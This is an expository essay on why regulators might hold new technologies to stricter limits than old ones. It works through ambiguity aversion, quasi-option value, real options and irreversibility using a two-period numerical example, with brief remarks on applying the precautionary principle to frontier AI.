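# Ambiguity aversion, quasi-option value and irreversibility as reasons for stricter limits on new technologies

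## What a novelty premium is and what it departs from

Regulators of health, safety and the environment often hold a new technology to a stricter limit than an old one that looks equally dangerous. A manufacturer needs a licence before selling a newly invented food additive, while long-used ingredients can be sold unless someone shows they are harmful. Many people find this sensible, but many economists find it wasteful. Defenders of the practice can draw on decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, for three arguments: nobody can put a reliable number on the new risk, waiting would bring information, and some outcomes cannot be undone. All three bear on current disputes over artificial intelligence.

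### Two forms of one premium

The *novelty premium* is the extra strictness that a regulator applies to a new technology compared with an established one that has the same best-estimate risk. The *best-estimate risk* is the average probability of harm across the models or expert opinions one takes seriously, weighted by how likely each is to be right.

A regulator can apply the premium by tolerating a lower chance of harm or by demanding a higher benefit before approval. The two are equivalent as long as the size of the harm is fixed. Suppose a technology might cause a harm of 100 units, and the regulator approves an established technology whenever its benefit per period at least covers its expected harm. At a 1% chance of harm, the *required benefit*, the smallest benefit per period at which the rule allows the technology, is 1.0. If the regulator adds a mark-up of a quarter for new technologies,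 the required benefit rises to 1.25, and the premium is 0.25. With a benefit of 1.0, a new technology may then carry a chance of harm of at most 0.8%, compared with 1% for an established one.

American law has long contained something like a novelty premium. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber 1983) sorted the federal safety statutes of the time into two procedures, standard-setting and screening. Agencies set standards for old risks such as cars, coal smoke and chemicals already in use. Business went on as before until an agency had evidence of a significant danger, and the law usually limited what the agency could make an industry pay. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and new pesticides faced screening, which meant they needed permission first, paid for the tests and had to prove the product acceptable. So a product whose danger lay between "acceptably safe" and "unacceptably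 hazardous" would be lawful if it was old but not if it was new. The difference in treatment could be large. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a cotton-dust standard that, on the agency's own estimate, would leave 15% of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease, because a stricter one would have cost the industry too much. The nuclear regulator had no duty to consider cost when it withheld a licence.

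The novelty premium is only the part of that gap that remains when benefits, control costs and best-estimate risks are all equal. Huber attributed the gap mainly to a belief within Congress that keeping a new risk out is cheaper than cleaning up an old one. Where that belief is true, even a regulator with no special worry about novelty would set a tighter limit for the new plant, because safety costs less there. Huber thought the belief plainly false as a general rule, because people who never get a useful drug are harmed.

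### The benchmark: expected value

A novelty premium departs from the rule of maximising expected value. A regulator who follows that rule multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the policy with the highest total. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, concludes that regulators concerned with expected costs and benefits should base safety limits on mean probabilities, not the upper bounds that many agencies use. Viscusi also assumes a risk-neutral government, for which an even chance of preventing 10 or 100 cancers is worth as much as preventing 55 for certain, unless people are especially concerned about deaths that come in clusters.

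Nichols and Zeckhauser work through an average of this kind in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). One set of assumptions puts the cancer risk from a chemical at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10,000. Scientists give the lower figure a 90% chance of being right. The expected risk is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 100,000, almost double the most likely figure and about a fifth of the cautious one. Most American agencies would have used the cautious figure. Relying on cautious figures can produce a novelty premium even where the legal limit is the same for everything, because the estimate rises with uncertainty. Road deaths are easy to count, but assessors have to guess how people will use a material that is not yet on the market, which leaves plenty of room for bad-case assumptions. These assumptions also compound. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles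 each one, the estimate comes out 32 times too high.

Under the benchmark, technologies with equal best-estimate risks get equal limits, and anyone who wants unequal limits must justify them. For example, an established technology might have a benefit of 1.1 per period and a new one a benefit of 1.2, each with an expected harm of 1.0. A regulator who requires a benefit of at least 1.0 from the established technology and 1.25 from the new one would allow the established one and reject the new one, despite its larger net benefit. If the two serve the same purpose, society loses 0.1 per period with no reduction in expected harm. Unequal caution can even increase harm. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and if the two are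 substitutes, banning B leads people to use A. A premium may still be justified, but its defender has to show what the expected-value calculation leaves out.

### Risk, ambiguity and a running example

One candidate is the quality of the probabilities, since averaging treats a poorly supported number the same as a well-supported one. Decision theorists speak of *risk* where the probabilities are known, as with a fair die or a machine with decades of accident records. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about what the probabilities are; Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction*, an article on legal decisions, gives "Knightian uncertainty" and "deep uncertainty" as other names for it. New technologies tend to be ambiguous because a precise estimate of a small probability takes a large sample, and there isn't one yet for a novel hazard (*Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, 2019). Some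 people prefer a known chance to an unknown one with the same best estimate. This is *ambiguity aversion*, and Aldy and Viscusi (2014), in *Environmental Risk and Uncertainty*, see a form of it in the strict regulation of synthetic chemicals.

The later sections use the following example. There are two periods and no discounting, so a loss in the second period counts as much as a loss in the first. Each harm is a loss of 100, and in each period a technology in use causes either one harm or none. The established technology has a known 1% chance of causing harm in each period. The new technology's chance is either 0.1% or 1.9%, the same in both periods, and the regulator thinks the two figures are equally likely. The new technology's best-estimate risk per period is therefore ½ × 0.1% + ½ × 1.9% = 1%.

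| | Established technology | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per period | 1%, known | 0.1% or 1.9%, equally likely |
| Best-estimate risk | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harm per period | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Required benefit, looking at one period | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A regulator that looks at one period requires a benefit of 1.0 from each technology, so there is no premium. If it knew the true chance of harm, it would require 0.1 or 1.9 from the new one. The half-and-half weights are a judgement, not a measured frequency, and experience would be slow to correct them. Even if the true chance were 1.9%, the probability of fifty periods without harm would be about 38%. Later sections keep these numbers and change only what the regulator can learn, what can be undone and how the regulator treats the ambiguity.

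### Attitudes that resemble a premium

Risk aversion, in the technical sense, is a willingness to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a gamble. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a homeowner who pays $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, when the expected loss is only $100. Within a single period, risk aversion gives a regulator no reason to be harder on the new technology. Write *p* for the chance of harm, *b* for the benefit and *u* for the regulator's utility. The value of approval is (1 − *p*)·*u*(*b*) + *p*·*u*(*b* − 100), which is linear in *p*, so an even mixture of 0.1% and 1.9% gives the same value as a known 1%, however curved *u* may be. Nichols and Zeckhauser make the point with two chemicals. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000.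 B's overall risk is 1 in 20,000, half of A's, although intuition may favour A. Risk aversion doesn't justify preferring A, because the possible outcomes for a person are the same with either chemical, getting cancer or not getting it.

This reasoning has a gap when there are several periods or many users. Ambiguity then makes harms cluster, because a technology of the bad kind is bad every time. In the running example, both technologies have an expected 0.02 harms over the two periods, but the chance of two harms is 1 in 10,000 for the established technology and 1.81 in 10,000 for the new one. A regulator who considers two harms more than twice as bad as one would therefore set a slightly stricter standard for the new technology. But this reflects a dislike of clustered harms, which would apply equally to an old technology whose accidents clustered with a known frequency. Nichols and Zeckhauser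 doubt that a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand scattered ones. Viscusi leaves the possibility open but regards it as a different matter from inflating the risk estimates.

Loss aversion and a preference for the status quo also single out new technologies, but because they disturb what people have rather than because little is known about them. People dislike losses far more than they like gains of the same size, and they measure both from their current position. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) describes how the harm a new technology might do then weighs as a loss, while the good it might have done weighs only as a gain forgone. Unfamiliar risks also worry people more than familiar ones that are statistically larger. These tendencies help to explain why the public wants a novelty premium, but they do not show that it should have one. Suppose two technologies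 reach a country on the same day, both new to it, but only one has fifty years of records from abroad. Loss aversion applies to both, since each would disturb what people have. A premium based on ignorance applies only to the technology without records, and it should shrink as records build up.

### The precautionary principle

The closest legal counterpart to the novelty premium is the *precautionary principle*, a family of legal and ethical rules that do not accept a lack of full proof of harm as a reason to leave a serious threat unregulated. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992): "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..."

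This is the standard weak form, which does little more than remove an excuse for inaction. It does not assign the burden of proof or distinguish new technologies from old ones. A regulator who maximises expected value already complies with it, by acting on a 1% chance of harm without waiting for certainty. Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism, useful against people who demand unambiguous evidence before spending anything. The wording does not presuppose ambiguity either. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that a regulator with a single, widely spread probability distribution also lacks full scientific certainty.

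The strong form does create a novelty premium. Its usual text is the Wingspread Statement, which a conference of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists issued in 1998. The statement applies to any threat to health or the environment, serious or not, has no clause about cost, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. That burden is harder to meet for a new technology than for an established one, because a new technology has no track record to use as evidence. How much harder depends on what counts as proof. Brent Blackwelder, then president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that where a significant risk is scientifically uncertain, decisions should prevent the activity until "scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto calls this version super-strong and reads it as a demand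 for 100% proof, which is more than criminal courts require. In the running example, no benefit would be large enough to get the new technology approved, even if its true chance of harm were 0.1%. The rule would not apply to the established technology, because its 1% chance of harm is not uncertain.

Sunstein takes a finer scale of precaution from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. In the mildest version, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. A stricter version adds a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm, which amounts to tolerating a lower chance of harm. The third version requires the best available technology, and the strictest prohibits an activity until its proponents show that it poses no appreciable risk. Stewart rejected the strong versions. He argued in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002) that uncertainty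 alone does not justify precaution, but that regulators should take account of society's aversion to large harms and of the value of further information.

The principle developed in environmental law, and people now apply it to *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which capabilities grow rapidly but evidence about the risks emerges slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that don't work and acting late may leave society exposed. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, recommend erring on the side of caution with AI while keeping the rules open to revision as evidence comes in.

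### Three arguments for a premium

The argument from ambiguity is that when a regulator has only a range of possible chances of harm, the bad end of that range should get more weight than it does in a plain average. The regulator knows the established technology's chance of harm but has only a range for the new one. The new technology's expected harm should therefore count for more than 1.0 per period, and its required benefit should rise to match.

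The argument from waiting goes back to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, which Heal and Millner (2017) cite as seminal. Information about the new risk will arrive with time or research, whether or not anyone uses the technology, while there is little left to learn about the established risk. A regulator who refuses the new technology now can still approve it later, but approval cannot be undone, whatever is learned afterward. The technology's benefit must therefore outweigh its expected harm plus the value of the choice that approval gives up, which economists call *quasi-option value*.

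The argument from irreversibility is that a regulator should require a larger benefit before risking a mistake that cannot be corrected. An outcome is *irreversible* if it cannot be undone, or if undoing it would take resources out of proportion to the original step. A regulator who mistakenly refuses a technology can approve it in the next period and lose only one period's benefit, but a mistaken approval that leads to an irreversible outcome continues to do harm in every later period. The argument applies especially to new technologies because they are more likely than established ones to have irreversible outcomes that nobody has yet seen.

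## Quasi-option value: what it is worth to wait for information

Even a risk-neutral regulator who assigns a single probability to every outcome and judges policies by expected value may have a reason to hold back from an irreversible step when more information is coming. Arrow and Fisher (1974) identified this reason in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* while studying whether to develop wild land, and concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity whose environmental costs are uncertain. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

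Cost-benefit analysts tended to replace each uncertain future benefit in such problems with its expected value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to doing the same. But if a botanist later finds something valuable on the land, the planner can still protect it only if the land has been left wild. A calculation that fixes every year's choice in advance omits this advantage of leaving the land wild.

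Arrow and Fisher called this advantage quasi-option value to distinguish it from option value, which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. Option value is the extra value of keeping a good available when future demand or supply is uncertain. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, recounts how later research traced Weisbrod's value to risk aversion, which Arrow and Fisher's value does not require.

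### Hanemann's two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument in a form Hanemann had devised a few years earlier. A planner controls a tract of wild land for two periods and decides in each whether to develop it. Development is permanent. The planner knows the first-period benefit, which is B₁(0) if the land stays wild and B₁(1) if it is developed. The second-period benefits, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ), depend on an unknown, θ, such as the medicinal value of a plant that grows there. The planner maximises expected benefits over the two periods. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing.

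The model has two versions. In one, nobody learns anything about θ before the second period, so the planner may as well choose for both periods at the start. In the other, the planner learns θ at the beginning of the second period, whether or not the land is still wild. *N* is the value of a first-period choice when no information will arrive, *I* is its value when information will arrive, and E denotes an expected value.

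| | Hold back now | Develop now |
|---|---|---|
| No information | *N*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} | *N*(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] |
| Information | *I*(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] | *I*(1) = *N*(1) |

Information adds nothing to the value of developing now, because the planner can no longer respond to it. It does change the value of holding back. Without information the planner compares two averages and takes the larger. With information the planner takes the better option for each possible θ, and only then does the averaging happen. Quasi-option value is the difference:

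QOV = *I*(0) − *N*(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

This difference is never negative. For every θ, the better of the two options is at least as good as development and at least as good as preservation, so its average value is at least as high as the larger of their two averages. The result also follows from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The difference is zero if the same option is best for every θ.

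The prospect of information can raise the value of waiting but cannot lower it, and it does not change the value of developing now. It can therefore turn a decision to develop into a decision to wait, but not the reverse. When the average second-period benefit is higher with development, developing now is worthwhile only if the first-period gain, B₁(1) − B₁(0), exceeds the quasi-option value.

### The required benefit rises from 1.0 to 1.3

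In the running example, approving the new technology corresponds to developing the land. Suppose that approval is irreversible, so a technology approved in the first period stays in use in the second. Suppose also that there is *learning by waiting*, meaning that a research programme will establish by the start of the second period whether the chance of harm is 0.1% or 1.9%, even if nobody uses the technology.

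If the benefit is 1.2 per period, approval now brings 2 × (1.2 − 1.0) = 0.4. If the regulator waits, it gets nothing in the first period. In the second, it approves the technology if the chance of harm is 0.1%, for a net benefit of 1.1, and refuses if the chance is 1.9%, because approval would bring a net loss of 0.7. Each case has a probability of one half, so waiting is worth 0.55 and the regulator should wait.

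Without the research programme, waiting would have been worth only 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, since the regulator would have approved in the second period on the same evidence. The quasi-option value is therefore 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35. This equals the expected loss the research prevents, since it has a one-half chance of averting a mistake that would lose 0.7.

| Benefit per period | Approve now | Wait, no information | Wait, with information | Quasi-option value |
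|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |

For a benefit *b* between 1.0 and 1.9, approving now is worth 2(*b* − 1) and waiting is worth ½(*b* − 0.1). The two are equal at *b* = 1.3, which is the new required benefit. The established technology's required benefit stays at 1.0, so the novelty premium is 0.3.

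The required benefit is the level of *b* at which the first period's net benefit, *b* − 1, equals the quasi-option value. Adding the 0.35 to 1.0 would give the wrong figure, because quasi-option value shrinks as the benefit rises. Wrongly approving a more useful technology causes a smaller loss.

The premium also depends on approval being irreversible. If the regulator could withdraw the technology at no cost, it could approve now, collect 0.2 in the first period, and keep the technology only if the research results were good. That plan is worth 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75, more than waiting, and the required benefit returns to 1.0.

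### The wild corn of Jalisco

Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a partly realistic case. In the 1970s a deliberate search found a wild relative of corn high in the Sierra de Manantlán, in the Mexican state of Jalisco, in an area that had been slated for development. Unlike ordinary corn, which farmers have to replant every year, the plant is perennial. It is also immune to several major corn viruses. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) estimated that a successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and ground preparation, a figure they called highly conjectural.

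Fisher and Hanemann estimated the option value with a simplified model of the American corn market. In the best case, a new variety would lower the price at which farmers begin to supply corn from about $1.97 to $1.25 a bushel, which would be worth $6.82 billion a year. They gave preservation a 25% chance of yielding any benefit. They gave development a 90% chance, with a benefit of up to $7 billion. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation.

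A planner who compared only those averages would expect to develop the land eventually, and so would develop it now for any first-period gain. But the plant may prove worth more than the development that would destroy it, and a planner who has waited can then keep the land wild. That possibility gives waiting an option value of $0.328 billion, about a tenth of the expected future benefit from development. Development should go ahead now only if its first-period benefit exceeds that of preservation by more than the option value.

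The numbers only illustrate the method. Fisher and Hanemann chose the probabilities themselves, and they admit to "cheating", because people already knew the plant existed by the time they wrote. Real estimates are scarce. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, reports a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. In that study, uncertainty justified more conservation, but quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The chapter also cites a 2000 analysis by Wesseler suggesting that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive quasi-option value.

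### Some misreadings

In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed the claim that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, *I*(0) − *I*(1), which can be negative. In the running example, at a benefit of 1.4, the quasi-option value is 0.25, but waiting is worth 0.15 less than approving now. Information would help a regulator who waited, but not enough to make up for the lost first period.

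A positive quasi-option value does not prove that waiting is best. Arrow and Fisher wrote that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, and the planner then weighs them against the costs in the usual way.

Freeman made a better point about how to use the concept, which Fisher and Hanemann accepted. Quasi-option value corrects a calculation that ignores learning, and is not a separate benefit to add to one that already allows for it. At a benefit of 1.2, a regulator who forgot about the research would compare 0.4 for approval with 0.2 for waiting, and approve. Fisher and Hanemann describe the correction as a shadow tax on development, a charge that exists only in the analyst's calculation. A charge of 0.35 lowers the value of approval to 0.05, so the regulator waits. Fisher and Krutilla get the same result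 with a subsidy to preservation.

A regulator who has already valued waiting at 0.55 doesn't need this correction, and making it anyway counts the information twice. At a benefit of 1.4, a regulator who made this mistake would add 0.25 to the correct value of waiting, 0.65, and get 0.90. Because that exceeds the 0.80 value of approval, it would turn down a technology it should have approved. Freeman and his later co-authors, whom the OECD chapter quotes, even say that someone who knows how to plan for learning has no reason to calculate quasi-option value, because they already know the best decision.

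Quasi-option value is also easy to confuse with the ordinary value of information, but Hanemann (1989), *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes them. Quasi-option value is the gain from information given that the planner waits. The value of information is the gain when the planner makes the best first choice both with and without the research. At a benefit of 1.2, the best plan without the research is to approve now, for 0.4, and the best plan with it is to wait, for 0.55. The regulator should therefore pay at most 0.15 for the research, not the quasi-option value of 0.35. At 1.4 the regulator should approve now either way, so the research is worth nothing, although the quasi-option value is still 0.25. In this model quasi-option value is never smaller than the value of information.

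### Quasi-option value and real options

Economists who study business investment have a similar concept, usually called *real option value*. A firm that builds a factory usually cannot get its money back, but it can often wait to see what happens to prices first, as Pindyck (1991) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* treats the chance to invest as something like a financial option, which is a right but not an obligation to buy an asset at a set price. Investing uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of the investment.

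Fisher argued in 1997 that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that in general they are not, and Traeger worked out the exact relation in *What's the Option?* (2013). Quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth with information than without it. The Dixit-Pindyck value is how much more the best available plan is worth to someone who can wait and learn than to someone who must invest now or never. At a benefit of 1.2 in the running example, the person who can wait gets 0.55 and the person who can't gets 0.4, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.15, while the quasi-option value is 0.35.

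*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) makes the same comparison with Dixit and Pindyck's own example. A factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year indefinitely. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $100 or $300 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600. Waiting to see the price and building only if it rises is worth $773, and committing now to build next year regardless is worth $545. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = $173. The quasi-option value is the difference between $773 and $545, which is about $227 using unrounded figures.

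Both values are correct, but each needs its own decision rule. If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, the regulator should wait; if it is zero, the ordinary expected-value test applies. Quasi-option value is easier to misuse because comparing it alone with the net present value of approval can give the wrong answer. A regulator who waits can still approve in the second period, and the expected gain from doing so without any news, which Traeger calls the simple option value, has to be added to the quasi-option value. At a benefit of 1.2, the quasi-option value is 0.35 and the simple option value is 0.2. Approving now has a net present value of 0.4, which is more than the quasi-option value but less than the sum of the two, 0.55, so the regulator should wait.

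Real option value is thus the more convenient guide to whether to wait, but quasi-option value is more useful for understanding why, since it separates what the regulator gains by learning from what it would have gained by approving late even without learning anything.

### When waiting justifies a premium

In the running example, waiting gives up the net benefit of the first period, *b* − 1, but avoids the loss from a bad technology in the second, which is ½(1.9 − *b*) on average. Anything that reduces the loss avoided or increases the benefit given up will shrink the premium.

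The information has to arrive in time. If the research programme has only an even chance of finishing before the second period, the required benefit falls from 1.3 to 1.18. With a one-in-ten chance, it is about 1.04. The kind of information matters as much. Suppose there is no research programme, and the regulator can only watch another country use the technology for one period. An accident there would raise the estimated harm from 1.0 to 1.81 and lead the regulator to refuse. But the chance of an accident is only 1%, and a period without one hardly changes the estimate, so the required benefit is about 1.008. A short wait to see whether anything goes wrong therefore justifies almost no premium when the harm is rare, whereas a study of how the harm comes about might justify a large one.

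The information must also be able to change the decision, so a regulator who intends to refuse a technology whatever the research finds cannot appeal to quasi-option value. Nor can a regulator who would approve it either way. Suppose a test is right 60% of the time, whichever kind of technology it examines. A bad result raises the expected harm to 1.18 and a good result lowers it to 0.82. If the benefit is 1.2, the regulator would approve the technology after either result and has no reason to wait for the test. The test can justify waiting only for less useful technologies, because the benefit needed to justify approving without waiting is 1.06. Graham-Tomasi proves something similar for a planner who is using up a natural resource over many periods. The prospect of better information makes the planner more cautious only if some of the possible news is good and some of it is bad.

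Finally, delay must save more than the regulator gives up by waiting. If the research takes two periods and leaves only one in which to use the answer, the required benefit drops to 1.18, because the regulator gives up twice as much for the same information. With ten periods ahead and an answer after the first, the required benefit rises to about 1.74, because a wrong approval would do damage in nine more periods. This is not far below the 1.9 the regulator would demand if it already knew the technology was of the bad kind. Discounting would lower the figure, and so would any benefit concentrated in the first period, such as a treatment for people who will not live to see the second.

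These results assume that the research goes ahead whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can learn about the technology only by using it, refusing permission may delay that knowledge as well as the risk. The results also assume an all-or-nothing choice, but regulators can often allow limited use, such as by licensing a few sites or a limited number of users. Hanemann found that some of the conclusions need changing once the planner can choose any level of development, and Graham-Tomasi notes that in a general model the prospect of information need not lead to more caution. Staying flexible makes information more useful, but the planner also gives something up to do so, and either effect can be larger. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports, however, that the tendency toward caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails where people are very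 unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

The simple rule still holds for one kind of partial approval. Fisher and Krutilla divide the land into plots and suppose that the benefit from each plot does not depend on what happens to the others. The planner then faces an all-or-nothing choice for each plot, and develops fewer plots when information is coming. A regulator could use the same reasoning to license a technology site by site, provided an accident at one site did no harm at the others. Fisher and Krutilla thought the independence of the plots was their least plausible assumption, and it would be even less plausible for a technology whose harms spread.

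## Irreversible harms, irreversible losses and irreversible rules

The novelty premium of 0.3 in the running example depends on approval being irreversible, but in one sense every act is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs only one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else, and if a drilling project starts five years late, nobody will have had its oil in the meantime. A regulator can't use this kind of irreversibility to choose between approval and refusal, because refusing a technology for a year is as final as approving it for a year. Permanence alone doesn't justify caution either, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but, as Sunstein notes, hardly calls for special precautions.

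### A test for irreversibility

The two-period model suggests a narrower meaning. For quasi-option value, an act is irreversible if it prevents the decision-maker from doing something they might want to do once the information arrives, or makes it harder. The holiday in Greece does not count, since the couple can go wherever they like next July. Approving a technology is irreversible in this sense if the regulator cannot later withdraw it.

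Irreversibility in this sense comes in degrees. A cleared primary forest, an example from the OECD chapter on quasi-option value, may grow back as a secondary forest that looks the same but has a different ecology. Sunstein suggests asking how much it would cost to reverse an effect, instead of whether it can be reversed. In the running example, suppose the regulator can withdraw the new technology after one period at a cost *c*, perhaps to compensate its owners. The required benefit is then 1 + *c*/2, because there is a one-half chance that the research will show the technology to be bad and the regulator will have to pay. A withdrawal cost of 0.2 gives a required benefit of 1.1, and a cost of 0.4 gives 1.2. At 0.6 the required benefit reaches 1.3 and stops rising. A bad technology with a benefit of 1.3 loses only 0.6 in the second period, so a regulator facing a higher withdrawal cost would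 leave it in use. The full premium therefore applies whenever withdrawal would cost more than the loss it would prevent, even if approval is not literally permanent.

A legal power to withdraw approval may also be less effective in practice than on paper. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, made a similar point in a 1989 appeal ruling on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before deciding on it. As Sunstein recounts, Breyer argued that people are psychologically reluctant to tear down what has already been built, so an agency that studies the effects only after building starts is unlikely to act on what it finds. Breyer thought courts should consider this risk when deciding whether to halt a project.

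The test applies to the act of approval, not to the harm. Even if the new technology kills someone in the first period, there is no premium as long as the regulator can withdraw the technology at no cost. The loss of 100 already reflects the permanence of death, as it does for the established technology. A permanent harm adds quasi-option value only if it also limits what the regulator can do later. Genetically modified crops could have this effect if they make pests more resistant, because withdrawing the crops would not make the pests vulnerable again.

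### Lost options and irreplaceable losses

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have two ideas in mind. One comes from environmental economics and concerns lost options, as quasi-option value does. The other comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of things that nothing can replace. People who mourn an extinct species mean that the loss is large, but also that the species was unique and that no sum of money or other good would be the same kind of thing.

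The wild corn of Jalisco shows how the two ideas differ. Suppose botanists had studied the plant thoroughly and found it useless for breeding. The option to preserve it for breeding would then have been worth nothing, and a planner who cared only about that option could have developed the land. Someone who thought the species irreplaceable would have regretted its extinction as much as before. No new information would have removed that regret, because it did not depend on whether the plant was useful.

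Only the first idea supports a premium based on the value of waiting. Sunstein says that it points to an "irreversibility premium", but that the second does not point to any particular level of precaution. People will pay only a certain amount to protect an endangered species, and they make similar trade-offs about friends and even children, so irreplaceable things are not infinitely valuable. A regulator should give more weight to the loss of something irreplaceable, but only because the harm is more severe. Suppose the regulator in the running example raises the harm from 100 to 150 because it would destroy something unique. In a single period, the required benefit rises from 1.0 to 1.5 for both technologies, so both limits become stricter but there is no novelty premium.

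Many environmental statutes and treaties mention irreversible damage without saying which idea they rely on. A defender of a novelty premium has to rely on the first idea or show that the new technology threatens a unique loss and the old one does not. That difference would be one of expected harm, which a regulator should count whether or not the technology is new.

### When refusal and precaution are irreversible too

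Delay also causes irreversible losses. If a new drug would have saved lives in the first period, the deaths of patients waiting for it are as irreversible as any deaths the drug might have caused. In the model, these deaths are part of the benefit the regulator gives up by waiting. They are a reason to approve the drug, in proportion to their number, but they have no quasi-option value of their own as long as the regulator can still approve it in the second period.

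Refusal can also close off later choices. The developer may go bankrupt, or the ban may gain supporters who keep it in place whatever the research shows. In the running example, if there were a 50% chance that the regulator could not lift a first-period ban, the required benefit would fall from 1.3 to about 1.13. If the ban were certain to be permanent, the required benefit would be 1.0. The case for waiting therefore depends on refusal being easier to undo than approval, which is not always true.

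Precautions against irreversible harm can cause irreversible harm of their own. Sunstein gives the example of nuclear power, which a country might expand to reduce its use of fossil fuels. Some American appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and that judges should halt the activity causing it. They made an exception where halting it would itself damage the environment, as when closing a logging road would leave diseased trees in place and let the infection spread through national forests. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides, though it added that environmental injury is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it.

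The theory that can justify delaying a new technology can also justify delaying a safety measure, because money spent on precaution may be impossible to recover. Suppose the technology is already in use and will remain so for ten periods, and a safety system would prevent all its harm for a one-off, unrecoverable cost. If the expected harm is 1.0 per period and nothing more will be learned, the system is worth buying now at any price up to 10. If research will show after the first period whether the technology is bad, the regulator should pay at most 2.9 now. At any higher price, it should wait and buy the system only if the technology proves to be bad. If the regulator could rent the system by the period, the prospect of research would make no difference, and it should pay up to 1.0 for the first period.

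### Kolstad and the case of climate policy

Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so a country that emits too much cannot quickly correct its mistake. But equipment that reduces emissions often has no other use, and IPCC (2007) warns that such long-lived investments can become "stranded" assets if the science or the policy changes.

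Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed how these two effects conflict when people expect to learn more about the damage. They may want to emit less now in case the damage is severe, but also to invest less in pollution control in case the damage is mild and the equipment is wasted. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises an earlier version of the analysis, in which Kolstad treated the pollutant as permanent. If cutting emissions involved no sunk cost, faster learning lowered emissions in the first period. If part of the cost was sunk, faster learning could raise or lower them.

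Kolstad's second paper on the question, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), used a numerical model of climate and economic growth and found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases. Gollier, Jullien and Treich give a possible reason in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000). The inability to remove these gases from the air limits a later decision-maker only if that person would want emissions below zero, which Gollier and his colleagues considered rather unlikely. Avoiding a permanent change has little quasi-option value if nobody is likely to want to reverse it.

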